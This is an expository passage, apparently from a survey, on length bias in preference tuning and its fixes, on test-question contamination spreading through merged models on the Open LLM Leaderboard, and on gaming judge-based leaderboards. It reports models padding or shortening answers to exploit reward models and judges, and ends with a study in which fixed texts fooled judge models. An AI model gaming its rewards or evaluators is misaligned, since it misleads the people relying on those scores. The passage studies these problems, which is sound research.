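Their remedy starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The rest follows the derivation of DPO. The best solution now contains $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$, so solving for the reward gives the same expression as before plus $\alpha|y|$. The $Z(x)$ term cancels again, and the result is the DPO loss with one extra term. If $u$ stands for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the new loss is

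$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(u+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The penalty has a plus sign because the added margin attributes part of the judge's preference to length, which leaves the model less to learn from the pair.

DPO weights each preference pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. At the start of training, $u$ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin is 1.0 and the weight falls to $\sigma(-1)=0.27$. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

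The penalty kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. At the same beta, it made no statistically significant difference to the win rate on either dataset. But when Park and colleagues compared models whose answers had the same average length, penalized models with a low beta did better than an ordinary DPO model with a beta of 0.5, by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. The penalty therefore let models move further from the reference model without making their answers longer. The experiments cover one small model and two datasets, and the method requires someone to identify the bias in advance.

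### Averaging or sampling the tokens

Other researchers attributed the longer answers to losses that compare total log-probabilities. An answer's total is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. If every token scores −0.5, a preferred answer of 200 tokens totals −100 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens totals −50. Training with such a loss would have to raise the probabilities of the longer answer's tokens a great deal before its total exceeded the shorter answer's.

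Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average per token instead, which is −0.5 for both answers. Their loss also drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

In the SimPO paper, removing the division by length from a Mistral-7B run made the model write long, repetitive text and lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, from 20.8 to 13.2 per cent. The rank correlation between the length of held-out answers and the model's average log-probability for them was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels part of the effect of length.

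A weaker correlation doesn't guarantee short answers. SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's in one of four settings and longer in the other three, by up to 26 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.

DPO's log-ratios are sums over tokens too. If the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token in both answers, a 200-token preferred answer leads a 100-token rejected one by 2 without being any better per token. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore learns too much from pairs whose preferred answer is longer and too little from the rest. Their experiment is more persuasive than the algebra, which doesn't settle the question because DPO also gives less weight to pairs with a large lead.

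The SamPO paper tested DPO on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. After DPO on the first set, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model averaged 50.99 per cent on five benchmarks. After DPO on the second, it averaged 40.59, nine points below its score before training. SamPO, the paper's alternative to DPO, counts every token of the shorter answer and a random sample of the same number of tokens from the longer one. Training on the second set with SamPO gave an average of 49.73. Pairs in which the shorter answer won may be unusual in other ways, but the DPO and SamPO runs on the second set used the same pairs, so DPO's loss function must account for most of the drop.

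Lu and colleagues also ran the competing methods on the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used, again with Pythia 2.8B. The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the SFT model's.

| Method | Dialogue win rate | Dialogue tokens | Summary win rate | Summary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.49 | 250 | 60.98 | 54 |
| DPO with Park's penalty | 68.95 | 246 | 58.13 | 47 |
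| SimPO | 78.91 | 15 | 33.33 | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.80 | 113 | 65.71 | 70 |
| DPO plus SFT on preferred answers | 86.12 | 41 | 45.68 | 41 |

Here the penalty hardly shortened the dialogue answers, which conflicts with the original results and suggests that its effect depends heavily on settings. SamPO more than halved the length of the dialogue answers but lengthened the summaries. SimPO often cut dialogue replies to almost nothing. In one case, the dataset's preferred answer offered to send some links, while SimPO's model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still rated most of these replies above the SFT model's, so it does not always favor longer answers.

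### When the pairs favour short answers

The same mechanisms can also make answers shorter. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge model preferred the shorter answer in 68 per cent of the pairs. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median output was 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Balancing the lengths across the whole dataset didn't help, because DPO learns from each pair separately. Keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters wasn't enough either, because the colloquial style favoured by the training is itself brief. Adding a little SFT on the preferred answers raised the median to 156.

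*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) has examples of preference tuning producing both short and long answers. Its preferred answers followed a short template, and ordinary DPO produced answers of 15 words. IPO, KTO and SamPO gave only the bare answer, in two words. The paper's own correction for style produced longer answers, with 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 at the end of training. Some ran past 1,000 words, and most of the sentences in a sample of those were repeats.

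Penalizing length can also make a different fault worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with and without a per-token penalty. The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and get more open-ended trivia questions wrong, while its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect.

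### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Most of the field evidence about length comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives a model 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, which in version 2 is also GPT-4 Turbo. For each pair, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

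Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length changes this score. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 per cent of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified notation is

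$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big((a_m-a_b)+c_m\tanh\big(\Delta/s\big)+(d_m-d_b)\,g_x\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $c_m$ is how much length matters for this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in length has less effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty $g_x$ of each instruction. After fitting, the program sets $\Delta$ to zero and recalculates the win rate.

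Suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, the difficulty term is zero, $c_m$ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer. Since $\tanh(1)=0.76$, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68 per cent. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 50 per cent.

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3 to 41.9–51.6. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Length can still affect the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one Llama 3 tune scored from 23 to 29 per cent depending on the length its instructions requested.

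### Open models after the correction

The top of the corrected leaderboard looked quite different in March 2024. The table lists some of the entries with the average length of their answers in characters, which was 2,049 for the baseline.

| Model | Weights | Length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | Open | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | Open | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
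| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | Open | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | Open | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 |

The three open models at the top of the table beat Claude 3 Opus on raw win rate, but each fell more than ten points behind it when Dubois and colleagues corrected for length. Park and colleagues plotted a similar pattern using an earlier length correction and proposed that DPO on length-biased data caused it.

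That is plausible, but the leaderboard can't confirm it. Qwen1.5 is also open and gained ten points, so answer length, rather than public weights, separates the models that gained from those that lost. The Snorkel entry picked the best of 16 answers to each instruction, and that selection could have favoured long answers without any change to the weights. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers of open models had been optimizing for AlpacaEval itself, which would produce the same results.

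Tülu 2 is better evidence, because the Allen Institute released versions of the model from before and after DPO. Lu and colleagues tested both 13-billion-parameter versions on AlpacaEval 2 and found that the average answer grew by 46 per cent, from 262 to 382 tokens. The raw win rate rose from 5.09 to 11.45 per cent, and the length-corrected win rate rose from 9.99 to 13.7 per cent. The model improved by both measures, but the corrected gain was only a little more than half the raw gain.

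DPO doesn't always make answers longer, even with the same data. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, its answers went from 421 tokens to 422. Meta had already preference-tuned that model, and its answers were long to begin with. Hobbyists who start from an instruct model may therefore get long answers that their own training did not cause.

### Excess length in newer models

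Average length on AlpacaEval mixes needless words with useful ones. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid this by using only requests for which a short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts of three kinds: 60 that are empty of meaning or too vague to answer, 126 factual questions, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's YapScore on a prompt is the number of extra characters:

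$$\text{YapScore}_i=\max(0,\;L_i-B_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the model's answer and $B_i$ that of the short one. Asked for the freezing point of water in Celsius, a model needs one character, "0". A reply of 147 characters that adds Fahrenheit and a note about air pressure scores 146. The overall YapIndex takes the median score for each kind of prompt and averages the three medians.

Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models available at the end of 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index at 22.7 characters, and GLM-4.5 had the highest at 1,427. Newer models were slightly more verbose, but the correlation with release date was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It cut DeepSeek V3.2's index from 426 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800.

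Verbosity can change quickly within one model family. GLM-4.6 scored 931 and GLM-4.7 scored 66, so the developer presumably changed something in training. Verbosity also depends on the request. GPT-4o wrote 49 extra characters on a typical factual question and 396 on a typical one-line coding request.

None of the 76 models in YapBench was tuned by a hobbyist, and Borisov and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference tuning. YapBench therefore does not directly test whether community models still have the problem. Its results do suggest that preference tuning alone does not explain long answers, since OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

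Other recent evidence suggests that the bias now varies with the source of the preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models ranked a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. An older model based on DeBERTa did so 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct solution was verbose but only 49.5 per cent when it was concise, no better than guessing. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise, including one from the Allen Institute that scored 81.2 per cent on concise solutions and 56.2 per cent on verbose ones. Training a language model against such a reward model might well shorten its answers.

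Training on human judgments can still make answers longer. Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train models of two sizes on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators, and answers grew longer at both sizes. Their method, which estimates how much annotators favour a named feature and discounts that preference, removed about half of the growth.

Training for mathematical reasoning can lengthen answers even without preference data. Some reinforcement-learning methods, including the widely used GRPO, can spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so the penalty per token is smaller when the answer is long. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. The effect was small and the test used only 100 problems, but this is a separate cause of longer answers, and counting tokens in a finished model's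 output would not identify it.

### When longer answers carry more information

Judges may also prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides a win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on an answer's length, and "information mass", which does. It attributes the wins of longer answers mainly to information mass. If so, a correction like AlpacaEval's removes some credit for useful information along with the credit for padding. The paper proposes comparing answers with reference answers of similar length instead.

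The first version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. But Dubois and colleagues argue that a bias the judge model shares with people becomes a problem once developers optimize for the judge, because they can then exploit it far beyond what occurs in ordinary answers.

Preference labels alone can't show how much of the preference for length is deserved. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for their model of annotators. If every annotator favours long answers, the labels are the same as if long answers were better by that amount. To separate these cases, someone has to decide how long answers should be or find evidence from outside the labels.

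Studies that checked answers for correctness have found that longer answers are more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, the long-answer model reliably got 443 questions right that both short-answer models got wrong, and the reverse happened on 303. Writing out recalled information seems to have helped the model reach the right answer, but when it was wrong, it usually gave a false account just as confidently. Borisov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models trained with RLHF did calculations on questions that required none, often introducing mistakes. GPT-4 preferred the long answers even when they were wrong and a short one was right.

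## Test questions in the training data, and the merges that spread them

The Open LLM Leaderboard used only tests with fixed right answers, so no judge could favor a long answer. Its rankings still became unreliable in late 2023, because many of the top models had trained on some of the test questions or were built from models that had.

The leaderboard had begun earlier that year as an internal tool. In Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 interview, its lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, recalls that a research team at Hugging Face could not reproduce the results in published papers, so it ran the models itself under one set of conditions. Hobbyists began to submit their own models, and by June 2024 the site had ranked about 7,400 models. Start-ups wrote to thank the maintainers for rankings that had won them funding.

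The site ranked models by their average score on six public tests. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short scene, and in Winogrande it chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. Only GSM8K required a written answer. For the other five, the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, which takes much less computation than having the model write. Anyone could download the questions and answers, so contamination (the presence of test questions in training data) could easily happen by accident.

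### TruthfulQA in the preference data

In December 2023, HDiffusion pointed out on the leaderboard's discussion page that two popular preference datasets, ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar, contained prompts from TruthfulQA (*Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*). Nectar labels each prompt with its source, so anyone could check. Someone had reported the same problem in UltraFeedback in an earlier thread. Cleaned copies of UltraFeedback also existed, and YodelJudo named two of them in *TruthfulQA contamination* when asking a company whether it had trained its model on the original.

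A preference pair built on a test question is close to an answer key. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and the leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of true and false answers. If GPT-4 rated the true answer higher, training and testing rewarded the same change in the model. The size of the effect also depends on how many such pairs the data contained. One user asked what share of the data came from TruthfulQA, but nobody in the thread had a figure.

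HDiffusion listed ten affected models, all from the leaderboard's top 20. Two were listed by mistake. Upstage had trained SOLAR on a copy of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute had removed the TruthfulQA prompts, and the other model was a fine-tuned version of SOLAR. HDiffusion corrected both entries. The pages for two more models were already gone, so HDiffusion could only say from memory what they had contained. Others could check the lineage of the remaining six.

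### Two lines of descent

Hobbyists picked parents for their merges by leaderboard score, so a contaminated model at the top soon had many descendants. One user described merges of merges that combined eight or more models, with extra tuning on contaminated data along the way. The table traces the two model lineages the threads discuss most. A documented link in the last column means one model descends from another, but it doesn't prove that either is contaminated.

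| Model | Direct source | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO | Nectar | Documented |
| trinity-v1 | Merge including LeoScorpius | Documented |
| go-bruins-v2.1.1 | trinity-v1 | Documented |
| quantum-dpo-v0.1 | go-bruins-v2.1.1 | Screenshot in the thread |
| GML-Mistral-merged-v1 | Merge of quantum-v0.01 and mistral-7b-dpo-v5 | Documented, but the link from quantum-v0.01 to go-bruins is an assumption |
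| MistralTrix-v1 | DPO tune of GML-Mistral-merged-v1 | Documented |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO tune of MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Documented, but with unknown preference data |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Merge including Marcoroni-7B-v3 | Documented |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Tune of Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Documented |
| Beagle14-7B | Merge including distilabeled-Marcoro14 | Documented |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | DPO tune of Beagle14-7B | Documented |

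The evidence of contamination in LeoScorpius, trinity-v1 and go-bruins is strong. Nectar's own labels show that it contains TruthfulQA prompts, and the models' lineage is public. When a maintainer called SaylorTwift tested the models HDiffusion had listed, the results indicated contamination on at least TruthfulQA.

The evidence is weaker for models further down the line of descent. CultriX made MistralTrix-v1 with Intel's preference pairs and almost exactly the settings Labonne used for NeuralHermes. In a leaderboard thread about MistralTrix, a user called kno10 first blamed a dataset that CultriX had not used, then reported the model because of its ancestors. Both grandparents were flagged for contamination, but the discussion linked from the flags gave no reason for either. Fourrier thought that the maintainers had linked the wrong thread or that someone had edited a comment. kno10 then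 found the screenshot connecting quantum-dpo-v0.1 to go-bruins, and treated quantum-dpo-v0.1 and quantum-v0.01 as the same model. kno10 had only a guess about mistral-7b-dpo-v5, based on how closely its scores matched those of a merge that included go-bruins and trinity-v1.

CultriX complained of a "guilty until proven innocent" approach, but withdrew the remark after learning that the maintainers had not flagged MistralTrix. The site hid merges by default.

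The Marcoroni line has the opposite weakness, because its descent is clear but nobody established that the model at its head was contaminated. Marcoroni's makers did not say what preference data they had used. In January 2024, rishiraj gave grounds for suspicion in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*. One of Marcoroni's ancestors was a version of una-cybertron-7b-v2, and the maintainers had flagged version 3 of that model, which shared a dataset with version 2. In HDiffusion's thread, another user noted that Marcoroni scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than its parent and called this impossible. An increase that large is possible, since NeuralHermes had gained more than that on the average of all six tests after DPO, but it was a fair reason to test for contamination.

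Marcoroni's makers then deleted it from Hugging Face. The maintainers do not usually flag deleted models, so they never flagged Marcoroni, though its descendants stayed on the leaderboard. HDiffusion corrected rishiraj's first draft, which wrongly described models as flagged, and urged care with accusations.

A commenter traced the line down to Beagle14 and NeuralBeagle14 and called both "definitely contaminated". The evidence is that strong only for their descent, not for the contamination itself. Labonne, whose tutorials had taught many hobbyists to tune and merge models, made both. Labonne replied that "all of these models (including mine of course) should be flagged". Labonne was embarrassed at having unknowingly spread contaminated models and had begun to rebuild from cleaner parent models.

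### How the contamination test works

Models tend to give unusually high probabilities to text they have trained on. A high probability alone is weak evidence of training, though, because any competent model can easily predict a plainly worded question. The maintainers' program therefore uses a second model as a reference to estimate how predictable the text would be without the suspected training. A user who tested trinity-v1 on GSM8K chose Mistral-7B, the base model trinity-v1 descends from, as the reference.

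For each benchmark, the program reports the share of items that fall below a cut-off of 0.1, and a high share suggests contamination. The share for trinity-v1 on GSM8K was 0.95. The TruthfulQA prompts in Nectar can't explain that result, so the model may have had a second source of contamination. Another user suggested that the maintainers check any model above 0.9 by hand.

Contamination test results in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. In the thread *New Leader!*, a user found that a model that had just reached first place, with an average of 78.55, reasoned poorly in private tests, and suspected contamination. Its makers replied that they had used only three datasets, all clean as far as they knew, and offered the contamination test's results of 0.47 for GSM8K and 0.44 for TruthfulQA as reassurance. But those results meant that almost half the items had fallen below the cut-off,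 and nobody in the thread could say what share a clean model would produce.

To choose a reference model, a tester has to know the suspect model's lineage, which model cards often left out. If the reference was also trained on the test questions, it predicts them well too, which hides the effect. Testing every model on the leaderboard would have meant running them all again, because the maintainers had not saved the probabilities. One user proposed testing only the popular ancestors of most merges, but that also depended on people recording parent models accurately.

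Later research has not produced a dependable replacement. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, tested several techniques on mathematics problems and found that none, alone or combined, reliably separated contaminated items from clean ones. The contaminated items had entered the models incidentally during large-scale pretraining, which Mathis thinks is harder to detect than contamination from fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't overturn the clearest findings from 2023, but it is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

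### Turdus, contaminated on purpose

Most developers of contaminated models did not know, or did not say, which test questions their models had seen. Hromada (2024) identified them in *udkai_Turdus*. Hromada made Turdus by giving Labonne's NeuralMarcoro14-7B one pass of DPO on about 1,200 altered Winogrande items. A companion model, Garrulus, had two passes. Hromada published Turdus to show what happened on the five tests that were not used in this training.

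| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 | +1.96 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 | +0.97 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 | −0.32 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 | +1.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 | −3.04 |
| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 | +0.21 |

On Winogrande itself, the leaderboard scores that udkai, the account behind the model, attached to its page give 86.66.

Hromada asked readers to consider the gain in the average before flagging the model. A gain of 0.21 points is too small to draw conclusions from. ARC has 1,172 test questions, so a score near 72 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answered the same questions, but it still covers only one training run.

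The three scores that rose all come from comparing the probabilities of possible answers, as Winogrande's does. The largest fall was on GSM8K, the only test where the model has to write out its answer. DPO on pairs of options may have taught the model to separate options more sharply, which helps with the format of these tests but not with arithmetic. This explanation is incomplete, because the MMLU score did not rise even though MMLU is also multiple choice.

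If the pattern is real, contamination with one benchmark can raise scores on others, and someone looking for a single suspicious score would miss part of the effect. The starting model, NeuralMarcoro14, further complicates the comparison. It came from the Marcoroni line, so its own scores may already have been too high.

### Picking the best of many

Merging by score would have inflated the rankings even with perfectly clean data. Suppose a hobbyist makes $n$ variants that are all equally good, with true ability $\mu$. Each measured score differs from $\mu$ by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, because a finite test happens to suit some variants better than others. With normally distributed errors, the expected score of the best variant is

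$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s_i\big]=\mu+\sigma\,m_n,\qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}z\;n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from it falls below $z$. The integrand covers the case in which one of the $n$ variants has error $z$ and the other $n-1$ have errors below $z$. The value of $m_n$ is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

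If 100 variants are equally good and noise in their scores has a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer will look about 2.5 points better than it is. On new questions, it would do no better than the others on average. If the developer releases only the winner, others can't tell that it was selected this way. This practice later distorted Chatbot Arena.

A standard error of one point is roughly right for a single test of ARC's size. The standard error of the leaderboard's average was smaller, probably nearer half a point, because two of its six tests have more than 10,000 questions each. The best of 100 variants would then gain about 1.25 points from noise. Variants with the same parents answer most questions alike, which reduces the gain further.

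But merging can carry the error forward. The questions never changed, so a winner's luck came from weights that happened to suit them, and a merge can inherit those weights. Suppose again that there is one point of noise, and that half of the parents' 2.5-point luck survives the merge. Their children all start 1.25 points too high, and the best of 100 looks about 3.75 points better than it is. Labonne's automerger, which drew its parents at random from the top 20, unintentionally repeated this kind of selection. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* now warns that merged models tend to score above their actual performance.

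Selection probably can't explain the largest gaps. One user in HDiffusion's thread estimated go-bruins's real average at about 66, not the 75 it had on the leaderboard. Nine points in an average of six tests is 54 points in total. TruthfulQA alone could not account for that, because go-bruins scored 70 on it and its real score would have to be 16. Either other tests were contaminated too, most likely GSM8K, or the estimate was too low.

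### The case for the flagged models

Some users thought these models were excellent. One user in HDiffusion's thread, who played text-based fantasy games with chatbots, had tried models with up to 30 billion weights and found Go-bruins-v2.1.1, with seven billion, the best. Another preferred it for writing dialogue and for understanding emotions and humour, and thought it sad that it should lose its place because of contamination.

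Fourrier answered that both things could be true. The tests measure skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, which may not matter to someone who wants a partner for a fantasy game. The user who had estimated go-bruins's real score took a similar view. That user found earlier favourites such as Zephyr and OpenHermes too one-dimensional, each with some glaring failure in storytelling, humour or long conversation, while merges like go-bruins had fewer such failures. But the merges had also lost some of the skill at logic and code that the original models had. Go-bruins and the other Mistral-7B fine-tunes answered nearly all of this user's hard questions wrong, while Mixtral Instruct, a larger model from Mistral AI, got most of them right.

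These are a few people's impressions, and those people had often tried the models because of their leaderboard rank. Still, the impressions suggest that merging improved conversation in a way that none of the leaderboard's six tests measured, so its scores were not evidence of the improvement.

In rishiraj's thread, the developer fblgit offered a more combative defence, blaming the tests and calling the flagging a witch hunt. fblgit had made the una-cybertron models and so had a stake in the outcome. fblgit argued that if GSM8K was the problem, the maintainers should replace it and score everyone again, because flagging on that basis would remove the entire top 50. fblgit also argued that a few GSM8K questions could not raise a model's ARC score by two points, so the improvement in these models had to be real. The case of Turdus weakens that argument, because about 1,200 items from a different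 test had accompanied a rise of almost exactly two points on ARC.

Labonne agreed with fblgit about the tests and thought nobody should use GSM8K or TruthfulQA. Labonne also thought the current merges performed better than the uncontaminated models. Labonne supported flagging, which removed a model from the leaderboard's default view but did not delete it from the Hub.

### Flags, then new tests

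The maintainers first responded by flagging contaminated models and hiding them by default. Users reported a suspected model by opening a thread, and a maintainer then investigated. This was slow, and Fourrier pointed out that every investigation delayed other work on the site. The maintainers also began to require a model card and a licence tag with each submission, but they had no way to make people declare the parent models or training data needed to trace a merge. Users suggested stricter measures, including a private set of questions for every benchmark and a pause of the leaderboard until someone had fixed the problem.

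In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons: models had reached human level on several of the tests, some tests contained errors, and newer models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The new tests were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, doctoral-level science questions; MuSR, long puzzles such as murder mysteries; the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact formatting instructions; and BBH, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. GPQA is behind a registration page, which blocks programs that scrape text for training but does not stop a person who wants the answers.

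The maintainers also changed the average. On a multiple-choice test, guessing earns points, so they rescaled every score:

$$\text{normalized score}=100\times\frac{\text{raw score}-\text{score from guessing}}{100-\text{score from guessing}}$$

with anything below the guessing level counted as zero. Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A leads. After rescaling, A has 0 and 4, B has 10 and 0, and B leads by 5 to 2. A's lead had come from guessing.

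To deal with the merges directly, Hugging Face introduced a list of recommended models and let users vote on which submissions to evaluate first. It had found top-ranked models that were the product of more than 20 successive steps of tuning and merging, and that hardly anyone used.

According to Latent Space, some models moved up to 50 places when the tests changed, most likely because they had overfitted the old tests or trained on them. That is plausible for many of them, but models can also fall on a new test for other reasons. Some models with high GSM8K scores dropped almost to zero on MATH, and Hugging Face noticed that chat tuning could make models so verbose that they did worse at mathematics. MATH also required a strict answer format. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts that in February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions after finding that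 its program had rejected correct MATH answers because of their formatting. The rescoring raised the average on that test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking, compared with up to 50 when the tests changed.

Not every preference-tuned model fell. Smaug-72B, from the developers of DPO-Positive, was in the old top ten and came sixth in the first new ranking.

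### Retirement, and what came after

Hugging Face stopped accepting submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard on 13 March 2025. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the maintainers stopped because models had improved at reasoning and at acting as agents, which the six tests did not assess. The second version had by then ranked 4,576 models. *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, lists a total of over 11,000 since 2023. The first version's scores, including those of contaminated entries, remain public in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*.

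The day after the closure, burtenshaw recommended leaderboards maintained by other groups in a post on Hugging Face, listing Chatbot Arena first. burtenshaw wrote that sharing the work seemed more sustainable than relying on one company. A hobbyist who claimed to have made the best-ranked tune of Mistral-7B objected angrily that the alternatives covered only the big providers' models, and that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their own. The objection had some merit, because hobbyists could submit models to the old leaderboard and Hugging Face would run the tests for free.

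A partial replacement arrived in February 2026. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced it, noting that scores had passed 91 per cent on MMLU and 94 per cent on GSM8K, and that papers, model cards and evaluation sites reported different results for the same models. Each benchmark dataset's page can now host its own leaderboard. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the system collects scores automatically from model pages and records every change. Anyone can propose a result. Contributors to Evaluation Cards, a community project that gathers results from many sources, can also send their results to this system.

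Hugging Face no longer runs every model under the same conditions, so a badge marks the results that someone has shown to be reproducible. The badge guards against careless or invented scores but not against contamination, because a model that has memorized the test questions will reproduce its inflated score every time.

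## Leaderboards decided by judge models and public votes

On AlpacaEval, a judge model picks the better of two replies, and on Chatbot Arena, a member of the public does. Neither leaderboard has an answer key, so memorizing answers helps little. A developer can still raise a model's rank without making it more useful, by training it to produce whatever the judge or the voters like.

### Snorkel's second place

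In January 2024 Snorkel AI, a company that prepares training data for businesses, submitted a fine-tuned version of Mistral to the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The company's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024) describes the training method. The model wrote several answers to each prompt in a set from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a ranking model from the Allen Institute, picked the best and worst answers, which the team used as the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The team then repeated the cycle. The model ranked second, behind GPT-4, for more than a month.

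By April the model had dropped to 12th. Newer models had overtaken it, but Snorkel AI attributes most of the fall to a length adjustment that its own team had asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to make. The team had noticed that PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge both favoured long answers, so training for higher PairRM scores also raised AlpacaEval scores. The adjustment lowered the model's score by almost five points.

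This could happen without anyone at Snorkel targeting the judge, because the two models shared a bias. Training may not explain all of the lost points, since the entry also used the best of 16 answers to each question.

### A fixed text that beat GPT-4

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far someone could deliberately exploit a judge model. They entered "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. Their best text had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model had 57.5 per cent. A similar text adapted to MT-Bench scored 9.55 out of 10. The team wrote these texts without using any of the benchmarks' questions.

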